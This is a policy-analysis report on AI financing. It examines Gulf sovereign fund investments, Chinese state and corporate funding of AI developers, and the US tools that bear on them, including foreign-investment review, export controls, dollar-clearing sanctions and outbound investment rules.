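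MGX is becoming a partial exception. This year it took money from outside investors, including pension funds, for the first time, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). In October its board discussed selling some holdings to pay investors early, which a fund with only one patient owner would have less reason to do.

### What the funds have promised and paid

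Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, set up MGX in 2024 with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX. It is also a partner in Stargate, a plan to build up to $500 billion of American data centers by 2029, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. MGX has not disclosed how much of the $500 billion it will pay.

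MGX's new fund has commitments of $49 billion (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio in the United States (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*). If it invested 80% of the fund there over an assumed five years, it would spend about $8 billion a year, less than 1% of the estimated $1.1 trillion that AI computing will cost in 2026.

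Some of these investments don't pay for new computing. MGX and its partners bought the Texas-based company Aligned Data Centers in a deal that valued it at about $40 billion, and the purchase price went to the previous owners. In 2024 Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the money went to FTX's creditors. MGX has a paper gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares, but it can't use that gain to pay for a data center until it sells some of the shares or borrows against them.

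PIF founded Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, in May 2025. Humain's targets far exceed its contracts. It wants 1.7 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027. That is almost four times the 467 megawatts the whole kingdom had in early 2026, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). Humain's Nvidia order is for at most 84 megawatts, of which 14 are due in 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

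Humain's funding is also well short of what its plan would cost. Aramco has bought 49% of the company for about $2.6 billion in cash, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). A non-binding $1.2 billion framework with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, has so far produced $667 million of loan agreements, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain is aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost $120 billion at an assumed $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips. Aramco's cash would cover about 2% of that. Humain has also invested abroad, putting $3 billion into xAI in February.

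The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined an Anthropic funding round in 2025 and another, worth $65 billion, in May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Gulf Times' *QIA participates in SambaNova's $1bn Series E funding round* (2026) reports that QIA also invested in xAI in January and joined a $1 billion round for the AI chip maker SambaNova in July. The $65 billion and $1 billion figures are totals for all investors, so they don't show how much QIA paid.

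Even less is public about the Kuwait Investment Authority, because Kuwaiti law restricts what it may reveal about its assets. In 2025 it joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, the group through which MGX, BlackRock and others bought Aligned.

### What the war with Iran did to the money

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran then attacked its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can send some of their oil by pipeline to ports outside the strait, but Kuwait and Qatar have no such route. The World Bank expected both economies to shrink by more than 5% this year, according to Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing*.

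Twelve days into the war, a Gulf official told Reuters that three of the region's four largest economies were reviewing their funds' investments and might withdraw some pledges or sell assets. The UAE denied any change of plan, according to Zawya's *UAE says no change to investment plans*, which also carried the Reuters report.

The cuts have so far been small. Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of the year, almost half of it in the United States, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). Some of these deals must have been agreed before the war. But The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026) describes a June survey by the consultancy Global SWF, which found that only QIA among the region's five biggest spenders had slowed since March, by about $2 billion a quarter. QIA still invested in AI,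 joining Anthropic's round in May and SambaNova's in July.

*Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that Global SWF expects Gulf sovereign funds to invest $136 billion over the year. That forecast may be too high, because the funds would have to invest about $82 billion in the second half, about 50% more than in the first.

The funds could keep investing because their assets are very large compared with a few months of lost export revenue. Suppose Kuwait exports 1.5 million barrels a day at $80 a barrel. If it exported nothing for 100 days, it would lose $12 billion, or about 1% of a fund with roughly $1 trillion. But if the losses lasted years, the government would need the fund's income for its budget and might also start selling the fund's assets.

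Fortune (2026) reported that an interim agreement in June provided for free passage through the strait, but in October AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) still described the war as ongoing. Global SWF's founder told Semafor that the Kuwait Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest fund, might have to support government budgets and invest less in private markets. Most of the AI stakes described here were private investments when the funds bought them.

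### Where Gulf money is sensitive to credit

PIF has less spare money than its size suggests. Much of its roughly $900 billion is in Saudi companies and building projects that it can't easily sell, and it was already moving money towards the domestic economy before the war. It also borrows in dollars and sold $4 billion of bonds in January 2025. Mubadala issues dollar bonds too.

Higher interest rates alone would barely affect either fund. If PIF borrowed $10 billion a year and its rate rose by two percentage points, each year's borrowing would cost an extra $200 million annually, about 0.02% of its assets. If investors refused to lend while oil income was low, PIF would have a bigger problem, because it would have to sell assets or cut spending.

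The shortage affects PIF's companies first. An adviser quoted by Hancock says PIF has told these companies to take less of the state's money. According to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), Humain now plans to sign up customers and use their contracts to attract lenders and outside shareholders. CoreWeave uses its customer contracts in much the same way. Humain is also preparing to list its shares, possibly in New York as well as Saudi Arabia. The more it depends on banks and foreign shareholders, the more it will be exposed to credit conditions and securities law.

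### Foreign-investment review

National security law also gives the United States powers over Gulf investors that have little to do with how the investors fund themselves. One is the review of foreign investment by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. A fund that buys 1% of OpenAI without any of these rights would normally fall outside the review. A fund that is at least 49% owned by a foreign state generally has to notify CFIUS before it acquires 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive company.

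The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it or order the investor to sell. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had made Aramco's venture fund, Prosperity7, sell its stake in Rain AI, a small American chip designer. A forced sale replaces the shareholder, but the company keeps the money it has already received. Blocking an investment in advance could deprive a company of funding, though a laboratory as popular with investors as Anthropic would probably raise the money elsewhere quickly.

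### Conditions on chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

American export controls give Washington a stronger hold, because the Gulf states want advanced chips for data centers at home. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce let UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies import such chips without individual licences. Everyone else in the UAE still needs one. The main conditions are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) and a law-firm summary, Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026):

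- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply for approval to keep their access.
- State-owned companies don't count as government agencies, so they need their own approval or a licence. Commerce says it will view licence applications involving MGX favourably.
- The approved American companies include OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta, but not Anthropic.
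- Approval doesn't override separate bans on dangerous uses and users.

The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI construction with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The chip rules therefore encourage Abu Dhabi to invest more in American data centers.

They may also change who owns Gulf companies. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, and that some experts link the talks to its need for chips after the deadline. No bank supervisor has had a comparable effect on a Gulf investor.

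Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group (The Straits Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*), so Humain still needs licences. In November 2025 Commerce allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, but did not publish the detailed terms. Humain's expanded Nvidia order is for about 27,000 chips, most of them newer and more powerful than the GB300, so the order may exceed the original allowance and Humain may need another licence.

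### A data center in Texas with a Gulf owner

Gulf money has helped fund the company that built a Texas data center used by a frontier developer. In October 2025, Mubadala's asset-management arm co-led an equity funding round of about $1.4 billion for Crusoe, which built the first Stargate campus, in Abilene. Oracle rents the campus and supplies its computing power to OpenAI.

To see which rules would matter, suppose an Abu Dhabi fund owns a new data center in Texas and rents it to OpenAI. The buildings cost $10 billion, of which American banks and insurers lent $9 billion and the fund put in $1 billion. The rent leaves $800 million a year after running costs, and the loans carry 6% interest.

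| | Full loans | Half the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Fund's own money | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Yearly interest | $540 million | $270 million |
| Yearly profit for the fund | $260 million | $530 million |
| Return on the fund's money | 26% | 9.6% |

If supervisors made the lenders halve their loans, the fund could still build the data center by paying another $4.5 billion itself. A private investor that needed a 15% annual return would probably withdraw, but a sovereign fund could accept 9.6%, especially if the investment helped its government get chips.

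The fund could not replace half the loans on many campuses at once. Doing so for ten would take $45 billion, whereas Mubadala, the region's most active fund, had invested a total of $26.2 billion this year by early October. Restrictions on American lenders could therefore slow a large building programme with Gulf owners, even though they would hardly affect a single site.

CFIUS might have no authority over the campus, because building on empty land does not involve buying an American business. The fund would generally need a review only if the land was close to certain military bases or other sensitive sites. If the fund bought an existing data center company instead, CFIUS could review the purchase. Even if the president later ordered the fund to sell, OpenAI could keep its lease and continue using the building.

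Chip licenses don't apply to the campus either, because the chips stay in the United States. Sanctions that cut the fund off from dollar payments could stop it from paying its builders, but Washington would be using them against a close military partner. Commerce could take the milder step of delaying chips for Abu Dhabi until the fund stopped investing in American data centers, but it would then have to abandon the matching investments it asked the UAE to make.

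## Chinese developers and state-directed finance

China's government has more ways to direct money into AI than the Gulf states do, but the country's leading developers still get most of their money from private profits, bank loans and share sales.

State-directed finance is money that a government supplies, or steers with cheap credit and instructions, to serve a policy. Descriptions of Chinese AI as "state-funded" often combine four kinds of money:

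- Government funds buy shares in companies, usually through professional managers.
- Policy banks, which exist to carry out government plans, and state-owned commercial banks lend to industries the government favours.
- Local governments pay subsidies, including computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for rented computing.
- Private companies such as Tencent spend their own profits.

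The last of these is self-funding, as it is at Meta. State-bank loans are harder to classify, since a state bank may lend to a company simply because it expects to be repaid.

### How a guidance fund raises and places money

A government guidance fund invests public money in other funds to attract more investors. A Chinese city might start one with 2 billion yuan, about $300 million at the autumn 2026 exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

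1. The guidance fund commits 400 million yuan to each of five venture funds.
2. Each venture fund raises another 1.6 billion yuan elsewhere, which brings the total to 10 billion.
3. The venture funds' managers choose companies within limits set by the city. Many cities have insisted on local investments, a practice that the central government discouraged in January 2025.
4. When the venture funds sell their shares, the city gets its part of the proceeds. It may accept a lower return than the other investors to persuade them to join.

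The city would probably announce a 10 billion yuan programme, although it supplied only a fifth of the money. The other investors may also be public bodies. Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *China's private equity and venture capital fundraising jumps 79.8% in H1* that state-backed investors supplied 74% of the 559 billion yuan that Chinese private equity and venture funds raised in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, private investors would have put 2.6 billion yuan into the city's programme.

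The national venture guidance fund works in a similar way. Its estimated total size is 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). The central government planned to supply about a tenth and raise the rest from local governments, state companies and private investors.

When this fund launched in December 2025, officials said it would mainly back start-ups worth less than 500 million yuan and invest no more than 50 million yuan in any one of them. DeepSeek is worth more than 600 times that valuation limit. The fund might help to create a frontier developer in the 2030s, but it can't pay for a large training run now.

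### The size of the main programmes

| Programme | Announced size | How the money arrives | Connection to leading model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) | Shareholders have about ten years to pay | Mostly indirect, through chip makers and their suppliers |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | Investments in companies and other funds | 1 billion yuan in each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds |
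| National venture guidance fund (2025) | 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) | Partners must supply most of it | Very little, because it backs small start-ups |
| Bank of China's AI programme (2025) | At least 1 trillion yuan over five years | Mostly credit, with at least 300 billion yuan in shares and bonds | Open to the whole industry, from chips to applications |

These programmes add up to 2.4 trillion yuan (about $360 billion), but that total is misleading. It counts the same 60 billion yuan twice, because the third chip fund is the main investor in the AI fund. Bank of China is also a shareholder in the chip fund.

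Payments lag far behind the announced amounts. By early 2025 the chip fund had committed about 224 billion yuan to three subsidiary funds, including the AI fund, but those funds still had to find companies and invest in them. The AI fund's two investments in DeepSeek equal about 3% of the fund's size, though it has probably paid out considerably more because it also backs other companies. If Bank of China spreads its programme evenly, it will provide about $30 billion a year, much of it to companies that don't train models.

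China's central bank also lends to banks at low rates so that they can lend to favoured borrowers, which is called relending. Xinhua reports that the central bank has raised its relending limit for technological innovation and equipment upgrades to 1.2 trillion yuan and lowered the rate to 1.25%. The relending covers many industries besides AI, and it overlaps with the banks' own programmes because a bank could use it to fund some of its AI loans.

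Computing vouchers could help a start-up rent chips for an experiment, but they are too small to make a difference to a large developer. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025, less than 1% of Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

### Spending and cash flow at the technology companies

Alibaba and Tencent now spend more on AI than their businesses bring in, as do several American hyperscalers. The figures below are in yuan and come from The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) and Tencent's own results, published a year earlier (Tencent, 2025).

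| | Capital spending, third quarter of 2025 | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2025 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 32 billion | 50.5 billion | −21.8 billion | −34.5 billion |
| Tencent | 13.0 billion | 81.4 billion | 58.5 billion | −69.1 billion |

Tencent's shortfall arose partly because it paid early for some of its AI computing. Without these prepayments, its free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan, so they must have come to about 86 billion. In a year, the company went from 102.4 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion of net debt. It expects capital spending to stay near its current level through 2027, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*.

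Tencent could cover shortfalls like this for some time without help from the state. In September 2025 it held 800.8 billion yuan of shares in other listed companies, more than 11 times its latest quarterly shortfall. Selling them all at once would lower their price, but it could sell some or borrow against them.

Alibaba has less room than Amazon to fund capital spending from its operating cash flow. Alibaba (2026) reported quarterly operating cash flow of 15.7 billion yuan, only 31% of its capital spending, while Amazon's covered 80% over the past year. Alibaba expects positive free cash flow in the second half of 2028, and its chief executive said it might lower its spending and computing targets, according to HK01's *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*.

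*Alibaba-Aktie* (2026) puts Alibaba's net cash at $32.9 billion. If Alibaba keeps drawing this down at the latest rate, about $5.1 billion a quarter, it would last about 19 months, until spring 2028. The net cash presumably includes the proceeds of a $10 billion share sale in August, without which it would last about 13 months.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, is private, and reports of its spending plans differ widely. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* relays a plan to spend more than 200 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) reports discussions of spending up to US$70 billion (the $89 billion is in Singapore dollars). ByteDance made a profit of about US$50 billion in 2025, which would pay for much of the spending.

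AI spending is already reducing ByteDance's profit. Its revenue rose about 30% in the first half of 2026, but its net profit fell slightly to $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Its net profit margin was about 16.7%, compared with 26% in 2023 (凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026)). If profit stayed at $20 billion per half-year and spending reached $70 billion, the year's profit would fall about $30 billion short of the spending, though profit is only a rough guide to available cash.

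Chinese companies' spending has risen so fast that forecasts from the spring are out of date. In May, 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026) cited forecasts that Tencent's capital spending would be 90 billion to 100 billion yuan in 2026. Tencent spent about 134 billion yuan in the second and third quarters alone.

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $30–70 billion | Press reports of its plans |
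| Alibaba | About $35 billion | Average of the last two quarters, over a year |
| Tencent | At least $32 billion | Second and third quarters, and a similar fourth |
| Baidu | About $6 billion | Industry forecast from May |
| Total | About $103–143 billion | |

This is more than the $50 billion to $100 billion estimated by scaling up Alibaba's three-year pledge. At the middle of the new range, Chinese companies and the Chinese state would account for about 11% of world spending on AI computing instead of 7%. The true share could be a little lower, because some of this capital spending is unrelated to AI.

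### DeepSeek, Z.AI and MiniMax

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computer models to trade shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought thousands of Nvidia chips for the fund and then started DeepSeek in 2023. Trading profits paid for its early models, so neither venture investors nor the state had to approve them.

DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026, in a round that raised more than $7.4 billion. Its founder, Liang, supplied about $3 billion. The national AI fund considered leading the round but invested only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The deal left Liang firmly in control (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

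DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) by October. State investors provided 27% of that money, up from 2% in the first round, and 19% of the total across both rounds. China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life were among the investors. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises these details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

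The state investors' 19% is about $4.4 billion. Without that money, DeepSeek would still have raised almost $19 billion. Tencent and the battery maker CATL (with its chairman) supplied more than all the state investors combined. The split depends on which investors count as state investors. 东方财富网 lists SMIC and CXMT, two chip makers with large state shareholders, among the industrial investors.

The state may also have more influence than its share of the money suggests. The national AI fund was exempt from the terms set for other outside investors in the first round. Those investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controls, give up their votes and keep their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner.

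Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has relied more on local governments. In early 2025 it raised about 1.8 billion yuan from investors linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It has since turned to the stock market for much larger sums. It raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In September it launched a $5 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds (bonds that investors can exchange for shares), according to 凤凰网. That is almost 19 times what the investors linked to the three cities provided.

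MiniMax, another laboratory, raised about $620 million in Hong Kong a day after Z.AI's listing. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was one of its main investors.

### Where Western money comes in

ByteDance signed a $29.6 billion loan with 28 banks in September. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, and ByteDance pledged no collateral, according to The Standard's *ByteDance secures US$29.6 billion loan in AI push, sources say*. ByteDance pays 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, less than a third of the margin on CoreWeave's best chip loan.

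Chuang reports in *ICBC, HSBC among major lenders on ByteDance's $30 billion financing* that 15 Chinese banks supplied $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total. That would almost have covered the $20 billion ByteDance originally wanted. ICBC, a state-owned bank, lent $3 billion. Chinese rules generally let a bank lend a single company up to 10% of the bank's capital, which for ICBC is more than $65 billion, so ICBC could have made the entire loan within that limit.

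Foreign banks are harder to replace when a borrower needs dollars. ByteDance will use the loan for projects outside China, including data centers in Southeast Asia. China restricts how much money companies can move abroad, so a yuan loan would be a poor substitute. But ByteDance also has a large foreign income. Its first-half profit and margin imply revenue of about $120 billion, and more than 30% of that came from outside China.

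Alibaba raised about $3.2 billion from convertible bonds in September 2025, mostly for cloud infrastructure. Chinese companies can also sell yuan bonds at home and in Hong Kong, so they could still borrow if they lost access to Western bond investors.

If Alibaba lost its New York listing, shareholders could exchange their American shares for Hong Kong ones. Tencent's main listing is in Hong Kong. Mainland investors can buy many Hong Kong shares, including Tencent's and Alibaba's, through a link between the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges.

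**Foreign shareholders.** The Dutch-listed investment company Prosus owns more than a fifth of Tencent, and ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of it. Forcing these shareholders to sell would take no cash from either company, as with a forced sale by a Gulf fund. It could lower the share price, and so the amount a company could raise by selling new shares, but Tencent has barely needed to sell any.

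American venture investors have largely withdrawn from Chinese AI. The named investors in DeepSeek's two funding rounds are nearly all Chinese. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that DeepSeek also plans to list in Shanghai early next year. Chinese regulators decide which companies may sell shares there.

### What Chinese developers would lose

The table estimates how much less money Chinese AI companies would have raised in 2026 if Western banks and investors had stopped providing new money while investors in mainland China and the Gulf continued. It treats all of ByteDance's non-Chinese lenders as Western, although some are from Singapore, and assumes that Western investors bought between half and all of the shares and bonds.

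| Source | Raised in 2026 | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's dollar loan | $29.6 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Alibaba's share sale | $10 billion | $5–10 billion |
| Z.AI's shares and convertible bonds | $5 billion | $2.5–5 billion |
| Other bonds sold abroad (assumed) | $5 billion | $2.5–5 billion |
| Foreign venture funds (assumed) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $50.6 billion | About $22–32 billion |

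The loss would equal about 18% to 26% of the four technology companies' estimated capital spending. If they and Z.AI could not replace a fifth to half of it, Chinese spending would fall by about 4% to 13%. The range for the unreplaced share is a judgment. ByteDance's profits and the strong demand for its loan support the low end, while the need for dollars abroad supports the high end.

The effect would vary greatly between companies, and DeepSeek would hardly be affected. Z.AI could lose up to $5 billion and has no profitable older business to offset the loss, so it would probably need more help from state funds or Chinese technology companies. Western finance therefore has more influence over China's listed laboratories than over the companies that fund most of the country's computing.

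American investment bans and sanctions could close some of these sources, but a fall in Western share prices could close several at once without any new rule.

### Limits of state-directed finance

State money doesn't always turn into useful computing, so the size of a fund can overstate the support companies get from it. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip company founded in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan with local government support. It ran out of money and closed without producing chips commercially. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the national chip fund or managed its money.

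The terms of state funding can also deter founders. Many Chinese funds, including state-backed ones, require a founder to buy back their shares if the company fails to go public by a certain date. This makes the investment more like a loan and can discourage the risky research that the funds are supposed to support. DeepSeek had enough willing investors to refuse such terms, but a young laboratory may not.

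Local governments have less to spend. Their income from land sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to less than 5 trillion in 2024, and the Ministry of Finance put their hidden debts at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. A city that struggles to repay its debts may keep a small voucher scheme but postpone payments into a guidance fund.

Venture funding is weaker evidence of a shortage than it used to be. Chinese funds raised less for several years after 2021, but Yang and Zhang report that fundraising rose by 79.8% and investment by 73.4% in the first half of 2026. State-backed investors supplied 74% of the new money, so the recovery depends heavily on public budgets. Private and foreign investors supplied only about 145 billion yuan (less than $22 billion) across all industries.

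Chinese companies also spend far less than their American rivals. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan as much as $725 billion of capital spending this year, five to seven times the estimate for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times argues that the real gap is smaller, because data centers cost much less to build in China.

The state can protect a smaller budget more easily. Companies would be unable to replace about $4 billion to $16 billion of the loss each year. Bank of China's programme could cover that alone if the bank lent at its planned pace and directed about half the money to these companies, but the bank would still have to find dollars for their projects abroad.

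## Sanctions, dollar payments and bans on investing abroad

Chinese companies that need dollars for data centers abroad depend on banks in New York, even when all their lenders are Chinese. Most dollar payments between foreign companies pass through those banks, so the United States can stop deals in which no American company takes part. A country's power to change what foreigners do outside its borders is called its extraterritorial reach.

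### A dollar payment between two foreign companies

Suppose a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary owes a Malaysian company $50 million for rented servers. The two companies' banks keep their dollars in accounts at larger New York banks, called correspondent banks.

1. The subsidiary tells its bank in Singapore to pay the $50 million.
2. The Singapore bank sends its New York correspondent a message asking it to take the money from its account there.
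3. The correspondent passes the money to the Malaysian bank's correspondent, through the Federal Reserve's payment system or a private clearing house. This step is called dollar clearing.
4. The second correspondent credits the Malaysian bank, which credits the server company.

A payment comes under American jurisdiction when the message reaches New York, because the correspondent bank there has to obey American sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in its case against the French bank BNP Paribas describes how such banks use filters to check each message for the names of sanctioned countries, companies and people. If the filter finds one, the bank blocks the payment.

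The main law behind these sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, also makes it a crime to willfully cause someone else to break them. If the Singapore bank hid the developer's name and the New York bank processed the payment unknowingly, the Singapore bank could be guilty.

A foreign bank can move dollars between two companies without going through New York if both have dollar accounts with it, because it only has to change two balances on its own books. But money that leaves the bank usually has to go through New York. Sudanese banks moved dollars within BNP's Geneva subsidiary to accounts belonging to other foreign banks, which then sent the money on through the United States without mentioning Sudan. American prosecutors had a case because this second transfer went through New York.

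### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions apply to US persons (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) and to transactions that pass through the country. If the US government imposed only primary sanctions on the developer in the example, the Malaysian company could still accept payment in yuan through Chinese banks.

Secondary sanctions would put that payment at risk too. They penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal has no American link, most often by cutting a foreign bank off from its correspondent banks in New York. In December 2023 the United States threatened to impose them on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry. Over the following months Chinese banks delayed or refused many Russian payments, including some in yuan.

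The threat is weaker against a bank that does little business in dollars. In 2012 the United States cut off Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that served Iranian banks, but it kept handling much of China's trade with Iran. China could similarly route a sanctioned developer's payments through one or two small banks.

Large international banks have much more to lose. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned parties in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. That was more than the bank's profit for 2013.

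New York's bank regulator also suspended BNP's dollar clearing for a year in the business lines where the misconduct was concentrated. It did this instead of revoking the bank's license, according to the NZ Herald. The suspension was especially damaging because BNP was one of the largest banks in trade finance, which runs mainly on dollars, but the authorities gave its clients six months to make other arrangements (Fortune (2014)).

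ByteDance is not under sanctions, but its $29.6 billion loan shows why a bank would quickly drop a developer that was. The loan's margin earns each of the 28 lenders an average of about $7 million a year. A penalty like BNP's would equal more than 1,200 years of that income. If ByteDance were under sanctions, a bank that saw even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a penalty each year would expect to lose more than it earned from the loan.

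### Four American tools

American lists of Chinese companies forbid different things, though news reports often call any of them a "blacklist". The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Tool | What it forbids | Who must comply | AI organisations it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full asset-blocking | Almost all dealings with the named party, whose American assets are frozen | US persons, and foreigners whose payments pass through the United States | No leading developer; possibly the start-up Shanghai Zhisuan |
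| Securities ban | Trading the named company's publicly traded shares and bonds | US persons | SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk |
| Entity List | Supplying goods, software and technology under American export rules without a license | Suppliers in any country | Z.AI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and an Alibaba subsidiary, among others |
| Outbound investment rule | Some private investments; investors must report others | US persons, who also have duties for foreign companies they control | No published list; coverage depends on what a company develops |

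**Asset-blocking** is the strictest of the four. It freezes all the target's property within American jurisdiction and generally bars US persons from transactions with the target, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026). In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, whose founder had stolen AI trade secrets from Google, and on the venture firm MiraclePlus for allegedly funding it. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that the measures may include asset freezes and banking restrictions. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan.

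**The securities ban.** This ban applies to companies on the Treasury's list of what it calls Chinese military-industrial complex companies. In December 2021 the Treasury added SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, three companies known for facial recognition, according to Seward & Kissel (2021). The ban covers only publicly traded securities, so it would not affect a private laboratory such as DeepSeek until the laboratory listed its shares.

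**The Entity List** is an export control that the Commerce Department runs. It restricts a listed company's supply of American chips but does not stop Americans from lending to the company or buying its shares, though a bank may not knowingly finance an illegal shipment. Commerce added the Beijing Academy in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

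An export control can still cost a developer money. On November 23, 2026, Commerce listed Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, and the cloud company Megaspeed. Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. That is about 12% of Alibaba's annual spending. If the listing keeps those companies from installing the chips, Alibaba may not get all the computing it paid for, although it holds some of their assets as security. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips.

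The Pentagon's list of companies that it says support China's military has little direct effect on funding. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, when the list already included Tencent. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that the designation limits military contracts and some research funding but imposes no broad sanctions by itself. Alibaba sold $10 billion of shares two months after it was added to the list.

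These tools all target foreign parties, so none of them limits what American investors and banks can provide to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

### The outbound investment rule

Since January 2, 2025, the United States has restricted some American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. The restrictions began with a presidential order, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Act had no immediate effect on investors because the Treasury first had to write new regulations (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025).

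The current outbound investment rule bans investment in companies whose AI systems are meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Whatever the system's purpose, the rule also bans investment if training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires investors to notify the Treasury if it took more than 10^23, according to Mondaq's *At Long Last, Final Rule For Outbound Investment Regulations Published* (2024).

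DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 fell between the two thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text). V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If none of DeepSeek's models had a banned purpose or took more computing than V3, an American fund could have bought private shares in the company in early 2025 as long as it reported the deal.

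Buying private shares in Z.AI was probably prohibited because the company was on the Entity List. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that an investment that would otherwise only need to be reported is prohibited if the company is on certain government lists, including the Entity List.

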